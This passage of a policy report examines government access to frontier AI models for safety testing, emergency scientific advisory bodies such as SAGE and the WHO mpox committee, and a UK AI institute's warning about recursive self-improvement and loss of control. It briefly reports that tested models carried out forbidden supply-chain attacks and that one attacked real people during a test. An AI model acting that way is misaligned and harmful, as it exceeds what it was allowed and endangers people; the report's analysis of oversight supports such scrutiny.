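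Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The policy itself may have lasted longer, since the American official described it as applying to every new frontier model.

According to NDTV Profit, Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the new arrangement would hold. He replied that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

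AISI has since published its results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range, and The Jakarta Post reports that AISI plans to run the same test on other companies' models. AISI clearly still has access to some of the strongest American models, though these results don't show that it gets them before release.

### What does the American government test?

Little is public about the American review that was supposed to come first. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to test certain frontier models, with the aim of improving cybersecurity and secure innovation. CAISI already had testing agreements with the largest developers. The finished framework was still secret in September, so outsiders couldn't check which models it covers, who tests them or what happens after a bad result.

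CAISI, now called CAISSI, seems poorly equipped for a central role. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. CAISSI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has run it since. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released AI safety reports.

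Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead officials to alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but such evidence would be hard to find without published reports.

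CAISSI also does not see its role in the network as that of a neutral laboratory. In February, when it was still called CAISI, it promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, as well as for sound measurement. Every government presumably advocates for its own interests to some extent, but this becomes a problem when the same government also decides which models the other members may test.

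### What is a second opinion worth if another state can withhold it?

When AISI has tested a model, the reliability of its findings depends on the quality of the test. A foreign government's power to withhold the next model doesn't make the measurements on this one less accurate.

Withholding even one model can distort an institute's overall picture of serious flaws. Suppose an institute finds 80% of the serious flaws in the models it tests, and another state lets it test nine of the year's ten models. If the flaws are spread evenly, it will find 72% of them. But a government worried about security is most likely to withhold the most capable model. If half of the serious flaws are in that model, the institute will find only 40%. In either case, the institute would sound well informed if it said it had tested nine-tenths of the year's models.

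If AISI gets access only after American testers have examined a model, the developer may have changed it by then, and the two institutes would test different versions. They could then disagree without either being wrong, and AISI couldn't find out why without seeing the earlier version. Waiting for the American review to finish could also leave AISI too little time to test the model before release.

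An institute might also avoid embarrassing the people whose goodwill it depends on, but AISI's conduct in the autumn suggests that it didn't. Within a week of the Politico report, it published the finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden supply-chain attacks, and its critical analysis of Mythos 5 followed in October. Still, readers see only what an institute publishes, so they can't rule out that AISI softened or dropped other findings.

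The second opinion may also be the only public one from a government. If CAISI doesn't publish its results and AISI has no access, the public must rely on the developer and the evaluators it invites. Even an occasional British report is therefore valuable. AISI could make its reports more informative by publishing a list of the major models released each year, saying for each whether it had access, to which version, and for how long before release. If AISI published no findings about a model, readers would then know whether it had found nothing or had never had access.

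Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should reduce its dependence on early access by doing more other work, such as helping private evaluators and developing ways to verify what AI agents have done. That would make the institute more resilient, but it wouldn't replace the tests AISI can't run without early access.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Institutes can test one group of capable models without asking the US government. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computers can download and examine them. The further these models trail the American ones, the less useful they are as a substitute.

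AISI found that two recent open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI has put the gap at about four months for open models in general.

These estimates don't conflict, because AISI's range is for one field and Epoch AI's figure is an average over many kinds of task. A model can be closer to the frontier in mathematics than in hacking. Neither is an estimate for China as a whole, because Chinese companies also have closed models, and companies elsewhere publish open ones.

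The choice of starting date can change the measured lag between two countries' models by months. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model in July that matches Heron on cyber tasks. The lag is five months if counted from February, when Heron went on general sale, but eight months if counted from November, when vetted customers began using it. Someone worried about what criminals can buy would count from February, while someone comparing the two countries' technical progress would count from November. The choice matters more now that developers restrict their best hacking models to selected partners.

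When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it compared their performance and cost, how easily an attacker could hijack them, and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. A model can be a few months behind in ability but much further behind in security, so reporting only the lag in months would leave out what a company most needs to know before using it.

If open Chinese models stay 4 to 7 months behind American ones on cyber tasks, AISI could learn roughly what a withheld American model can do by testing a Chinese one about half a year later. That would help defenders prepare, because criminals could download the same Chinese model. The test would not show how Mythos 5.1 itself behaves, including whether it would attack real people during a test, as Mythos 5 did.

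## How does emergency scientific advice handle conflicting evidence?

The joint reports on bisphenol A appeared 16 months after EFSA's draft, but in an epidemic or an oil spill, a government may have to act within days, while its experts still disagree. It can convene an emergency advisory group, a body of experts that gives decision-makers a joint view of the evidence during one crisis. The cases below come from public health, an oil spill and a nuclear accident, so they are only analogies for AI. They are relevant because several competent teams had given different answers to what looked like the same question.

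### How SAGE works

Britain's emergency advisory group is the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The government first used it for swine flu in 2009, and later for volcanic ash, the Salisbury chemical attack and Covid-19, among other crises. Under the UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), it works in five steps:

1. The Prime Minister's Office, after consulting the Cabinet Office and the department responsible for the risk, activates COBR. This is the set of meetings, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, in which ministers and officials agree the response.
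2. COBR activates SAGE if it needs coordinated scientific advice. If a risk is growing but hasn't yet required COBR, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser can call a "precautionary SAGE".
3. The Chief Scientific Adviser usually chairs SAGE, and the Chief Medical Officer may co-chair it in a health emergency. A secretariat of civil servants finds the participants.
4. Sub-groups take on separate pieces of work, such as modelling. At least one participant from each attends the relevant SAGE meetings, and SAGE reviews the sub-groups' work as far as time allows.
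5. One or more representatives, usually including the Chief Scientific Adviser when ministers are present, explain the advice to COBR, where ministers decide.

SAGE covers science and technology, including the social sciences. Ministers get legal advice, economic advice and intelligence separately, and a policy team in COBR combines it all.

Under the guidance, ministers should hear how many of the experts agree, where the others differ and why, and what causes the remaining uncertainty. Whoever represents SAGE has to be able to explain the full range of views, including those from other specialities, which is a heavy burden for one or two people. The chair also clears SAGE's papers and minutes, and the guidance sets out no procedure for participants to attach their own statements if they think the chair has understated an objection.

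The guidance also allows advice to differ for good reasons. Local emergencies have their own advisory cells, which answer to local commanders. During the 2009 flu pandemic, some places received different advice from the rest of the country because they had many cases. Under the guidance, SAGE and the local cells should make sure that everyone understands such differences.

### Who does the work between emergencies?

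SAGE normally closes once ministers no longer need to make joint decisions about a crisis, but standing committees such as the New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group (NERVTAG) continue. In normal times, NERVTAG helps the public health agency assess new viruses and advises the health department on how many face masks and respirators to stockpile, according to the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*. When Covid-19 appeared, NERVTAG held its first extraordinary meeting on 13 January 2020.

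A standing group of epidemic modellers, SPI-M, became a formal sub-group of SAGE at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Behavioural scientists had no standing group, so in February 2020 the government had to reconvene SPI-B, the group it had convened for the 2009 pandemic.

An existing committee can become SAGE, join it as a sub-group, or stay outside and keep in contact. Staying outside makes sense when the committee's independence is especially valuable. In each case, its members already know the subject and one another, which saves time in an emergency.

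A standing committee's weakness is that its members have prepared for the emergency they expected. SPI-M, the Scientific Pandemic Influenza group on Modelling, was named for influenza, but the pandemic that came was Covid-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry, found a broader problem in its first report, which covered the years before the pandemic. According to The Independent, it concluded that the groups advising on preparedness lacked the freedom to express dissenting views. Civil Service World quotes its finding that groupthink was a "systemic flaw" that affected officials, experts and ministers. A government that wants its standing committee to challenge the official plan probably has to ask for this explicitly, because nothing forces members to do it between emergencies.

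### From several models to one range

During the pandemic, several teams of modellers estimated R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. SPI-M issued regular consensus statements about the spread of the virus, and the government published R as a range.

An invented example shows the difficulty of producing such a range. Suppose three teams report these estimates, each with a 90% confidence interval:

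| Team | Estimate of R | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |

If the teams' errors were independent and their stated margins were right, the combined estimate would be 1.0, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.06. That interval is far too narrow. The intervals of Team A and Team C don't overlap, so at least one of these teams has probably underestimated its error. A random-effects meta-analysis, a standard statistical method that treats the disagreement between the teams as additional uncertainty, gives an interval from 0.81 to 1.19. Also correcting for having only three teams widens the interval to between 0.66 and 1.34.

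As with structured expert elicitation, no formula can correct an error that all the teams share, such as relying on hospital data that arrive a week late.

A minister who sees only the combined range learns that the epidemic may be growing or shrinking, but not that Team A is confident it is shrinking and Team C is confident it is growing. This disagreement is useful to know about because the two teams might be using different data, and someone could check within a day which data are out of date. If all three teams had instead reported a reproduction number of 1.0 with very wide intervals, there would be no such quick check. The advisory group should therefore publish the separate estimates next to the combined one.

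### Criticisms of SAGE during the pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on government decision-making on 20 November 2025 (Doughty Street Chambers, *Report published in Module 2 of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, 2025). Its chair, Baroness Hallett, summed up the governments' response as "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*). She was much less critical of the scientists. The Inquiry's summary, reproduced by the local blog East Devon Watch in *Covid Inquiry* (2025), says SAGE provided high-quality advice at extreme pace. The Inquiry's criticisms of SAGE concern how the group operated.

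One complaint is that SAGE drew its participants from too small a circle. The organisers recruited through existing networks and professional connections, and relied on people who could take time off from their normal jobs. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland at first had no clear way to access SAGE's discussions. The guidelines already called for a wide range of disciplines and warned against relying too much on particular experts, but nobody had a systematic process for following them.

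According to the summary on East Devon Watch, the Inquiry also recommends open recruitment of experts and representation for the devolved governments. Under the current guidance, which predates the Inquiry's report, organisers should choose the most appropriate experts rather than the most accessible, but an official with two days to fill a committee will find that hard. Open recruitment would have to happen before an emergency, so that the secretariat has a list of successful applicants it can use at once.

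SAGE was also secretive at first. In earlier crises the government had published minutes and lists of participants only after the crisis was over, and its guidelines in early 2020 still recommended this. In May 2020 SAGE began to release minutes, research papers and participants' names. It promised to publish within a month of each meeting but sometimes missed that deadline. If infections double every week, there will be sixteen times as many after four weeks, so the advice in the minutes may no longer apply by the time they are published.

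Secrecy has a purpose when publication would help an attacker. The minutes about the Salisbury attack, for example, remained classified. The current guidance allows a separate sub-group of security-cleared experts to handle such evidence without publishing its conclusions. It calls for everything else to be published but sets no deadline.

The most visible response to the secrecy was Independent SAGE, a rival group launched in May 2020 by David King, a former Chief Scientific Adviser. Its members discussed the evidence in public and recommended policies. It gave the public a second opinion while the official one was still hard to follow, but it could not replace SAGE, because a group outside government has less access to unpublished data. The similar names also made the two groups easy to confuse. Independent SAGE's policy recommendations were useful to people who wanted clear proposals,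 but they made it harder to tell whether the two groups disagreed about the virus or about what to do.

Critics also worried that SAGE's search for consensus suppressed dissent. A written submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) responds that "consensus" was widely misunderstood. It says SAGE's task was to summarise the state of knowledge, including how certain it was and why, which did not require anyone to suppress disagreement. Many participants had told the Inquiry that the discussions were robust. I find this convincing about the discussions themselves, but it doesn't show whether ministers heard about the disagreements, since a robust discussion can still be summarised in a single cautious sentence. The best test would be to compare the participants' own notes with the minutes and with what the Chief Scientific Adviser told COBR.

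The last criticism is that the arrangement made it unclear who was responsible for decisions. Ministers often said that they were "following the science", although science can't determine how many weeks of schooling a child should lose to prevent a given number of infections. The current guidance states that evidence should inform decisions without dictating them. The confusion was worse because people could eventually read the epidemiologists' papers but had much less to read about the economic costs. The Inquiry wants the government to extend the same transparency principles to other technical advice, which would make it easier to see what ministers had weighed up.

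Even good advice is of limited use if the body that receives it meets too late or in the wrong form. According to the Institute for Government, the Inquiry criticised the prime minister for not chairing COBR on Covid-19 until March 2020 and found that COBR was poorly suited to a long crisis.

### How does the World Health Organization handle a split committee?

The World Health Organization (WHO) separates advice from decisions more sharply. Under the International Health Regulations, its Director-General convenes a committee of experts for a particular outbreak. The committee advises on whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", the WHO's highest alert, and the Director-General then decides. According to *Monkeypox as a PHEIC* (Wenham and Eccleston-Turner, 2022), the outbreak must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through international spread,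 and potentially require a coordinated international response.

In 2022 mpox, then called monkeypox, spread through countries that had rarely seen it. The World Health Organization's emergency committee first met on 23 June. Eleven members opposed declaring an emergency and three supported it, according to Fortune (2022), and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one. By the second meeting, on 21 July, countries had reported more than 14,500 cases. The committee split again, and two days later Tedros declared an emergency.

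Tedros gave the second count as nine against and six in favour, according to Dawn's *Monkeypox outbreak constitutes global health emergency*. Fortune's article has these numbers reversed, which makes the decision look as if it followed the majority. The official meeting report, WHO (2022), confirms that 15 members took part but doesn't give the count.

The report presents both sides' arguments next to each other, without naming who made them. The supporters thought mpox met all three criteria. They pointed to rising case numbers, which were probably underestimates, and expected further waves. The opponents replied that most cases were in 12 countries, some of which showed early signs of stabilising, and that the disease seemed mild. They also thought targeted measures could still stop it, since nearly all cases were among men who have sex with men.

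Much of the argument was about the effects of the declaration rather than about the virus. Opponents feared that it would increase stigma, especially in countries that criminalise homosexuality, and create unnecessary demand for scarce vaccines. Supporters thought that it would release money and improve access to vaccines, and that governments should tackle stigma directly instead of treating it as a reason not to make the declaration.

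EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*, a repost of a news article, quotes Clare Wenham's criticism that the process was inconsistent. She thinks mpox clearly met the legal criteria, so the committee should have been able to agree. Governments will take the alert seriously only if they trust the WHO to decide on it the same way each time. The official report partly supports her criticism, because a fear of stigma has no bearing on whether a disease is spreading internationally. The WHO could ask committee members whether the outbreak meets the criteria and whether a declaration would help, and record the answers separately. The Director-General would then know whether they disagreed about the evidence or about the likely effects of his decision.

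The Conversation (2022) describes Tedros's decision as the first time a Director-General had side-stepped the committee to declare an emergency. The article that EATG reposted originally had a headline saying that Tedros "rejected" the committee's advice, which its editors corrected. The correction seems right because, although a majority had opposed the declaration, the committee hadn't reached a consensus and so had no joint advice for him to reject. He took responsibility for the decision, and anyone who disagreed could read the opposing arguments in the same document.

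When a committee is unanimous, it still advises and the Director-General still decides, but the separation is harder to notice. In June 2025 the committee on a later mpox outbreak agreed that the emergency was continuing, and the Director-General concurred, according to WHO's *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025).

### How much oil was leaking from the Deepwater Horizon well?

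On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and oil began to leak from a BP well. The US government revised its estimate of the leak five times. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a staff draft from the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, describes these revisions.

| Date in 2010 | Official estimate, barrels a day | Main basis |
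|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Apparently a BP figure without supporting documents |
| 28 April | 5,000 | One government scientist's view of how fast the oil was moving |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 19,000 | The overlap between three methods |
| 10 June | 20,000 to 40,000 | The combined judgements of six experts on video |
| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 | Video, sonar and pressure readings |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 | Pressure readings and a model of the reservoir |

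The figure of 5,000 came from a one-page email by a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). He assumed that a mixture of oil and gas was leaving a hole 40 centimetres wide at 15 centimetres per second, and that half of the mixture was oil, which gives about 5,100 barrels of oil a day. But he noted that the speed could be anything from 7 to 30 centimetres per second, which gives between about 2,400 and 10,200 barrels a day. His estimate left out a second leak, from a kink in the pipe.

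He called the figure very rough and meant it as a warning that the official estimate of 1,000 was several times too low. His superiors announced "as much as 5,000" without giving his range or method, and that remained the official estimate for a month.

Outsiders made better estimates with less information. On 27 April John Amos of SkyTruth, a group that analyses satellite images, estimated 5,000 to 20,000 barrels a day from the size of the slick. On 1 May the oceanographer Ian MacDonald estimated 26,500. Both assumed that all the oil had reached the surface. *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (McNutt, Camilli and colleagues, 2012) later concluded that just over 2 million barrels had remained in the deep sea. That is about half of what escaped into the water, so any estimate based only on the slick would have been too low.

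On 12 May BP released a thirty-second video of the main leak. Within a day, three scientists had used it to estimate the flow. Their estimates ranged from 10,000 to 50,000 barrels a day, assuming the mixture was half oil. One of them, Steven Wereley, used software that tracks the billows in the plume from frame to frame. BP dismissed the estimates and told a radio station that nobody could measure the flow accurately. After BP released a video of the second leak, Wereley raised his total to about 50,000 barrels a day.

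### What went wrong when experts compared their methods?

On 19 May the commanders of the response created the Flow Rate Technical Group, which included Wereley and other outside scientists. Three teams used different methods, and the US Department of the Interior's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing* (2010) reported that 12,000 to 19,000 barrels a day was the only range consistent with all their results.

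Looking for the overlap between several methods was a mistake here because the team that analysed the video had reported 12,000 to 25,000 barrels as a range of *minimum* values. The group treated it as a complete range and so ruled out the correct answer of 60,000 barrels, even though a leak of that size is consistent with a minimum of 25,000.

At least two members objected publicly the next day, telling PBS NewsHour that the numbers were only a lower bound (*Amount of Leaking Oil May Still Exceed Federal Estimates, Scientists Say*, 2010). The commission's staff later learned that a few members of the video team had also estimated maximum values, several of them above 50,000. The government published neither these estimates nor the appendices showing how the team's members disagreed. Its official reason was that the video was too poor for a reliable upper limit. That was a fair reason not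 to announce 50,000 as its estimate, but the government could have said that it didn't know the upper limit and that some of its experts thought it was above 50,000.

Better measurements resolved the conflict. On 31 May a team from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution measured the plumes with sonar and acoustic sensors. Its first result went almost unnoticed, apparently because the team gave it in cubic metres per second. In June a team under the energy secretary, Steven Chu, had BP put a pressure sensor above the well, and the readings led to an estimate of about 60,000 barrels a day. In July, pressure readings from a new cap gave a rate of about 53,000 barrels a day, within 10%, just before the well was closed. The scientists worked backwards from the fall in pressure to calculate a flow of 62,000 barrels on the first day and about 4.9 million in total.

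Several methods now agreed, but they were not fully independent. The government's calculation used the Woods Hole finding that 43.7% of the mixture was oil, and the Woods Hole team used the government's figure for July to calculate its own total. A team led by NOAA provided stronger confirmation, reaching a very similar result from separate chemical measurements without using any of the video or pipe data.

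Scientists had agreed on an estimate, but a federal judge, Carl Barbier, still had to decide in 2015 how much oil BP could be fined for. *Judge's Ruling on Gulf Oil Spill Lowers Ceiling on the Fine* (Schwartz, 2015) reports that he found 4 million barrels had left the well. This was roughly midway between the two sides' estimates, and Biz New Orleans' *Judge* quotes his view that nobody could know the amount "with precision". His figure was below the government's margin of error, which started at about 4.4 million barrels. A court has to choose a number even when each side has undermined the other's calculations, and choosing one near the middle is a way to decide a case, not evidence that the true amount is near the middle.

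### Did the low estimates affect the response?

The officials in charge insisted that they had never relied on the estimates of 1,000 or 5,000 barrels a day and had prepared for the worst case, which other documents put at 60,000 or more. If so, the conflicting estimates had little effect on the number of ships and booms they sent. The commission's staff had not finished checking this claim and thought that the low figures might have hindered the attempts to close the well.

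The public couldn't know about the worst case because the government didn't publish it. The staff were told that NOAA had asked the White House budget office to let it release some of its worst-case models and that the office had refused. Officials were therefore telling people to ignore the official estimate without saying which one they were using. The staff concluded that this damaged trust, and that trust matters in a disaster because people must decide whether to believe official statements about seafood and beaches.

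A second argument followed in August, when the government published an "oil budget" that divided the oil into categories. A White House adviser, Carol Browner, said on television that more than three-quarters of the oil was gone. On the same day NOAA's administrator, Jane Lubchenco, said that at least half was. They were using the same document:

| Category | Share of the oil |
|---|---|
| Recovered, burned or skimmed | 25% |
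| Evaporated or dissolved | 25% |
| Dispersed as small droplets | 24% |
| Remaining | 26% |

Browner had counted the dispersed droplets as gone, but Lubchenco had not. The oil budget was a tool to help crews find oil they could still clean up, so neither total measured how much oil had disappeared. A definition of "gone" would have explained why the two officials differed, whereas more research on the leak would not have.

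### Why did the evacuation distances at Fukushima differ?

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan evacuated people within 20 km, while US regulators advised Americans within 50 miles (about 80 km) to leave, an area about sixteen times as large. The British government activated its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gave it its own source of scientific advice.

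The experts may have agreed about the state of the reactors and still recommended different evacuation distances, because the distance also depends on how much radioactive material might still escape, which way the wind might carry it, and what dose is acceptable. An adviser who plans for the worst plausible release will recommend a much longer distance than one who plans for the most likely release, even if both trust the same measurements.

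The two governments were also advising different people. Japan had to move its own residents, including hospital patients, out of their homes, and evacuation can itself cause deaths. The United States was advising a small number of foreigners, many of whom could leave fairly easily. If leaving is ten times as harmful for a resident as for a visitor, and radiation would harm them equally, the visitor should leave at one-tenth of the risk, so both distances could be reasonable.

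A government that receives two conflicting distances should ask each adviser what release, weather and acceptable dose they assumed before it asks who is right. If the assumptions match but the distances still differ, the advisers disagree about the science.

### Which design choices matter most?

The three advisory groups handled disagreement differently:

| | SAGE during Covid-19 | WHO committee on mpox | Flow Rate Technical Group |
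|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or temporary | Temporary, with standing committees behind it | Temporary | Temporary, created a month after the explosion |
| One voice or several | One coordinated view | Two sets of arguments | One official range |
| Who decided | Ministers | The Director-General | The commanders of the response |
| Treatment of dissent | The chair reported it to ministers | Published, without names | Partly withheld |
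| Speed of publication | At first only after the crisis, later usually within weeks | With the decision | Ranges at once, methods late or never |

A temporary group can include the experts that a crisis requires, but finding them takes time. The Flow Rate Technical Group started a month late, after the government had already committed itself to an estimate of 5,000 barrels a day. NERVTAG could meet within days of the first reports of a new virus because it already existed. The best arrangement is probably a standing committee that does the regular work and keeps a list of outside experts, plus a temporary group that can overrule the committee's assumptions when the crisis differs from the one it prepared for.

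Whether experts should give a single answer depends on the audience. Crews at sea need one instruction about where to go. Ministers choosing between policies need to know how much the estimates vary, which a single number can hide. A group can serve both by giving one summary with the separate estimates attached. The greater danger is that people state a single estimate with more certainty each time they repeat it, as when a scientist's rough range turned into 5,000 barrels a day.

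When experts advise but don't decide, they can report an unwelcome finding without having to defend a policy, and the decision-maker can't blame them for the outcome. This works only if the experts are asked about the evidence. Once WHO members were also weighing stigma and the demand for vaccines, a vote against a declaration no longer showed what they thought about the outbreak. The advice should include such considerations under a separate heading.

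Dissent is most useful when readers get both the reasons for it and the vote count. The WHO published detailed reasons but gave the count only at a press briefing, and at least one outlet got it wrong. Publishing only the count would have been worse, because readers can't learn from a nine-to-six vote what would change anyone's mind. Some members can instead publish a short minority statement saying where they reject the majority's conclusion and why. This provides the reasons without a long negotiation over the wording of the main report. Members may need anonymity if they are likely to face harassment, although readers then can't check whether a dissenter is an expert on the disputed point.

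Publishing early is risky because the first figures are often wrong. But the official estimate of the oil leak was wrong for a month anyway, and outsiders produced much better estimates within a day of seeing thirty seconds of video. A government can limit the damage from an early error by publishing the method and range along with the figure, so that others can find the mistake. When publication would help an attacker, a second group of experts with security clearance can review the evidence instead, as a second evaluator could review the material that Anthropic redacted.

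## Which designs from emergency advice have been used for AI?

There is no public record of Britain activating SAGE for AI, or of another government convening a similar group for an AI emergency. The closest match is probably the special meeting on loss-of-control incidents that the EU's scientific panel on AI, a standing body, held in October 2026. NERVTAG had held a similar special meeting about a new virus in January 2020. The EU panel's meeting led to questions for developers, whereas SAGE would have been expected to give ministers a joint view of the evidence.

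Governments have borrowed some parts of emergency advice for AI, and there are proposals to borrow more:

| Status | Design | Relation to emergency advice |
|---|---|---|
| In use | EU scientific panel, International AI Safety Report, UN scientific panel | Standing expert advice, mainly for normal times |
| Partly borrowed | Frontier AI Taskforce, later AISI | Organised like the body that bought Britain's Covid vaccines |
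| Partly borrowed | AISI's letter to the Prime Minister, AI Cabinet Committee | Resembles the route from SAGE to COBR, but without a panel of outside experts |
| Proposed | Emergency powers over developers, planning in phases, capability-based planning | Adapts general emergency planning to AI |

### What did the Frontier AI Taskforce borrow?

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI back to this meeting, so the idea of a government body to examine AI models came partly from a conversation with the companies that make them. Sunak recalls the three men saying that AI was accelerating faster than even they had expected, with profound implications for jobs and national security.

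That year the government created what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million and a technology investor, Ian Hogarth, as chair. The government said it had modelled the taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce.

The Vaccine Taskforce's job was to get vaccines to Britain. Under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, it signed contracts for several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and it supported trials and manufacturing. Other bodies handled the scientific questions on which experts might disagree. The medicines regulator decided whether a vaccine was safe and effective enough to use, a committee on vaccination advised on who should get it first, and SAGE advised on the epidemic.

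The AI taskforce copied four features of the Vaccine Taskforce: a leader from outside government, its own budget, fast hiring and direct access to the prime minister. These suited a body that had to build a technical team within months. AISI still describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government".

The division of labour between the Vaccine Taskforce and the regulator did not carry over to AI. The regulator could still refuse a vaccine that the Taskforce had been too optimistic about, but no British regulator has the job of reassessing a model if AISI misjudges it.

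The taskforce soon became permanent. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that it was becoming the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced a week earlier. Britain now has a technical team in place before any AI emergency, which avoids the late start that hampered the Flow Rate Technical Group, which began work a month after the oil started leaking.

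Ministers still decide what that team looks for. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the work would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. According to the science and technology department's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A government may reasonably set priorities, but an adviser with a narrow brief is less likely to notice a danger outside it.

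### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors wrote a four-page letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, which the government published the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned about the direction of the whole field rather than reporting on a particular model.

Burnham read passages to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other parliamentary committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes those passages, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* adds a statement about safety techniques. The main claims differ in how certain they are:

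| Claim | Stated certainty |
|---|---|
| AI companies use AI to build their next models, and this is accelerating | There is "evidence" for it |
| AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement | "Highly uncertain" |
| AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them | The directors believe this, but "remain highly uncertain" |
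| Today's safety techniques may be inadequate for much more capable systems | The techniques have "significant limitations", and there is "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate |

An outsider could check whether AI is speeding up its own development, but would mostly need records that only the developers hold. METR saw such records at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion in early November.

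The statement about safety techniques and the conclusion that danger cannot be ruled out both describe the limits of the evidence. The first would still have been fair if the techniques later turned out to work.

The central warning, as Burnham read it out, contains no probability. An expert who thinks there is a 2% chance of losing control of AI and one who thinks there is a 60% chance might both say that it "could" happen and that they are highly uncertain. The difference hardly matters for a decision to start international talks, which both experts would probably support, but it would matter a great deal if Burnham had to decide whether to take a model off the market. A quick round of structured expert elicitation among AISI's researchers would have shown him how much their estimates varied.

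According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarises a Politico report, the letter also says that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun, and that several authorities and AI companies warn that the technology may already be crossing safety thresholds. If the first point is right, a government that waits for clear signs will convene its experts too late.

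### How did the advice reach ministers?

The letter took a much shorter route than SAGE's advice. On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The letter is dated Sunday, and on Monday he read from it in Parliament and the government published it at his request, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also sent the MPs his own two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

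This was a clear improvement on SAGE, which in 2020 sometimes took more than a month to publish its minutes. Publication also protects advisers from misquotation, because listeners easily lose track of who said what when a minister reads advice aloud and comments on it. The Straits Times, using a Reuters report, attributes to the letter a remark that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", while Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) attributes the same words to Burnham.

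The short route also left out several steps. SAGE would have brought in specialists from several organisations and told ministers where they disagreed. The AISI letter gives only AISI's position and is signed by its two directors. There is no public sign that outside experts reviewed the letter or that AISI's researchers had a way to record dissent.

Downing Street says that Prime Minister Burnham formed his view from conversations with both AISI and the heads of the companies. In a SAGE activation, independent experts would normally examine a company's claims before the chair summarised the evidence for ministers. Burnham was right to ask Amodei and Hassabis, who know more than almost anyone about their own companies' models. But if they had contradicted AISI on a technical point, he would have needed someone else to tell him who was correct.

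AISI could not have played that part, because it would have been one side of the dispute. It also helps the companies make their models safer, which makes the part even harder for it to play. Burnham has now offered the companies AISI's help with evaluations, and has asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

The institute is also close to the people it advises. In August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) says that she would divide her time between the two jobs and report directly to the then Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, and to the technology secretary. The AI Security Institute's page on GOV.UK now describes it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, although its own website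 still places it in the science department. Closeness helps warnings reach leaders quickly, but it may also make advisers reluctant to send unwelcome ones. There is no sign of that reluctance in this letter, which delivered an unwelcome message.

### What is the AI Cabinet Committee for?

On the same day, Burnham announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. Its counterpart in the SAGE system is COBR, because ministers make decisions in both. The announcement does not include the names of the committee's members or of the body that will give it scientific advice.

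The committee's purpose is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. Elected ministers are the right people to weigh the two, but their scientific advisers should assess the danger separately. Otherwise, a reader of the advice won't know whether the advisers thought the risk was low or the benefits were high. The WHO's experts on mpox had a similar problem when they weighed stigma together with the spread of the virus.

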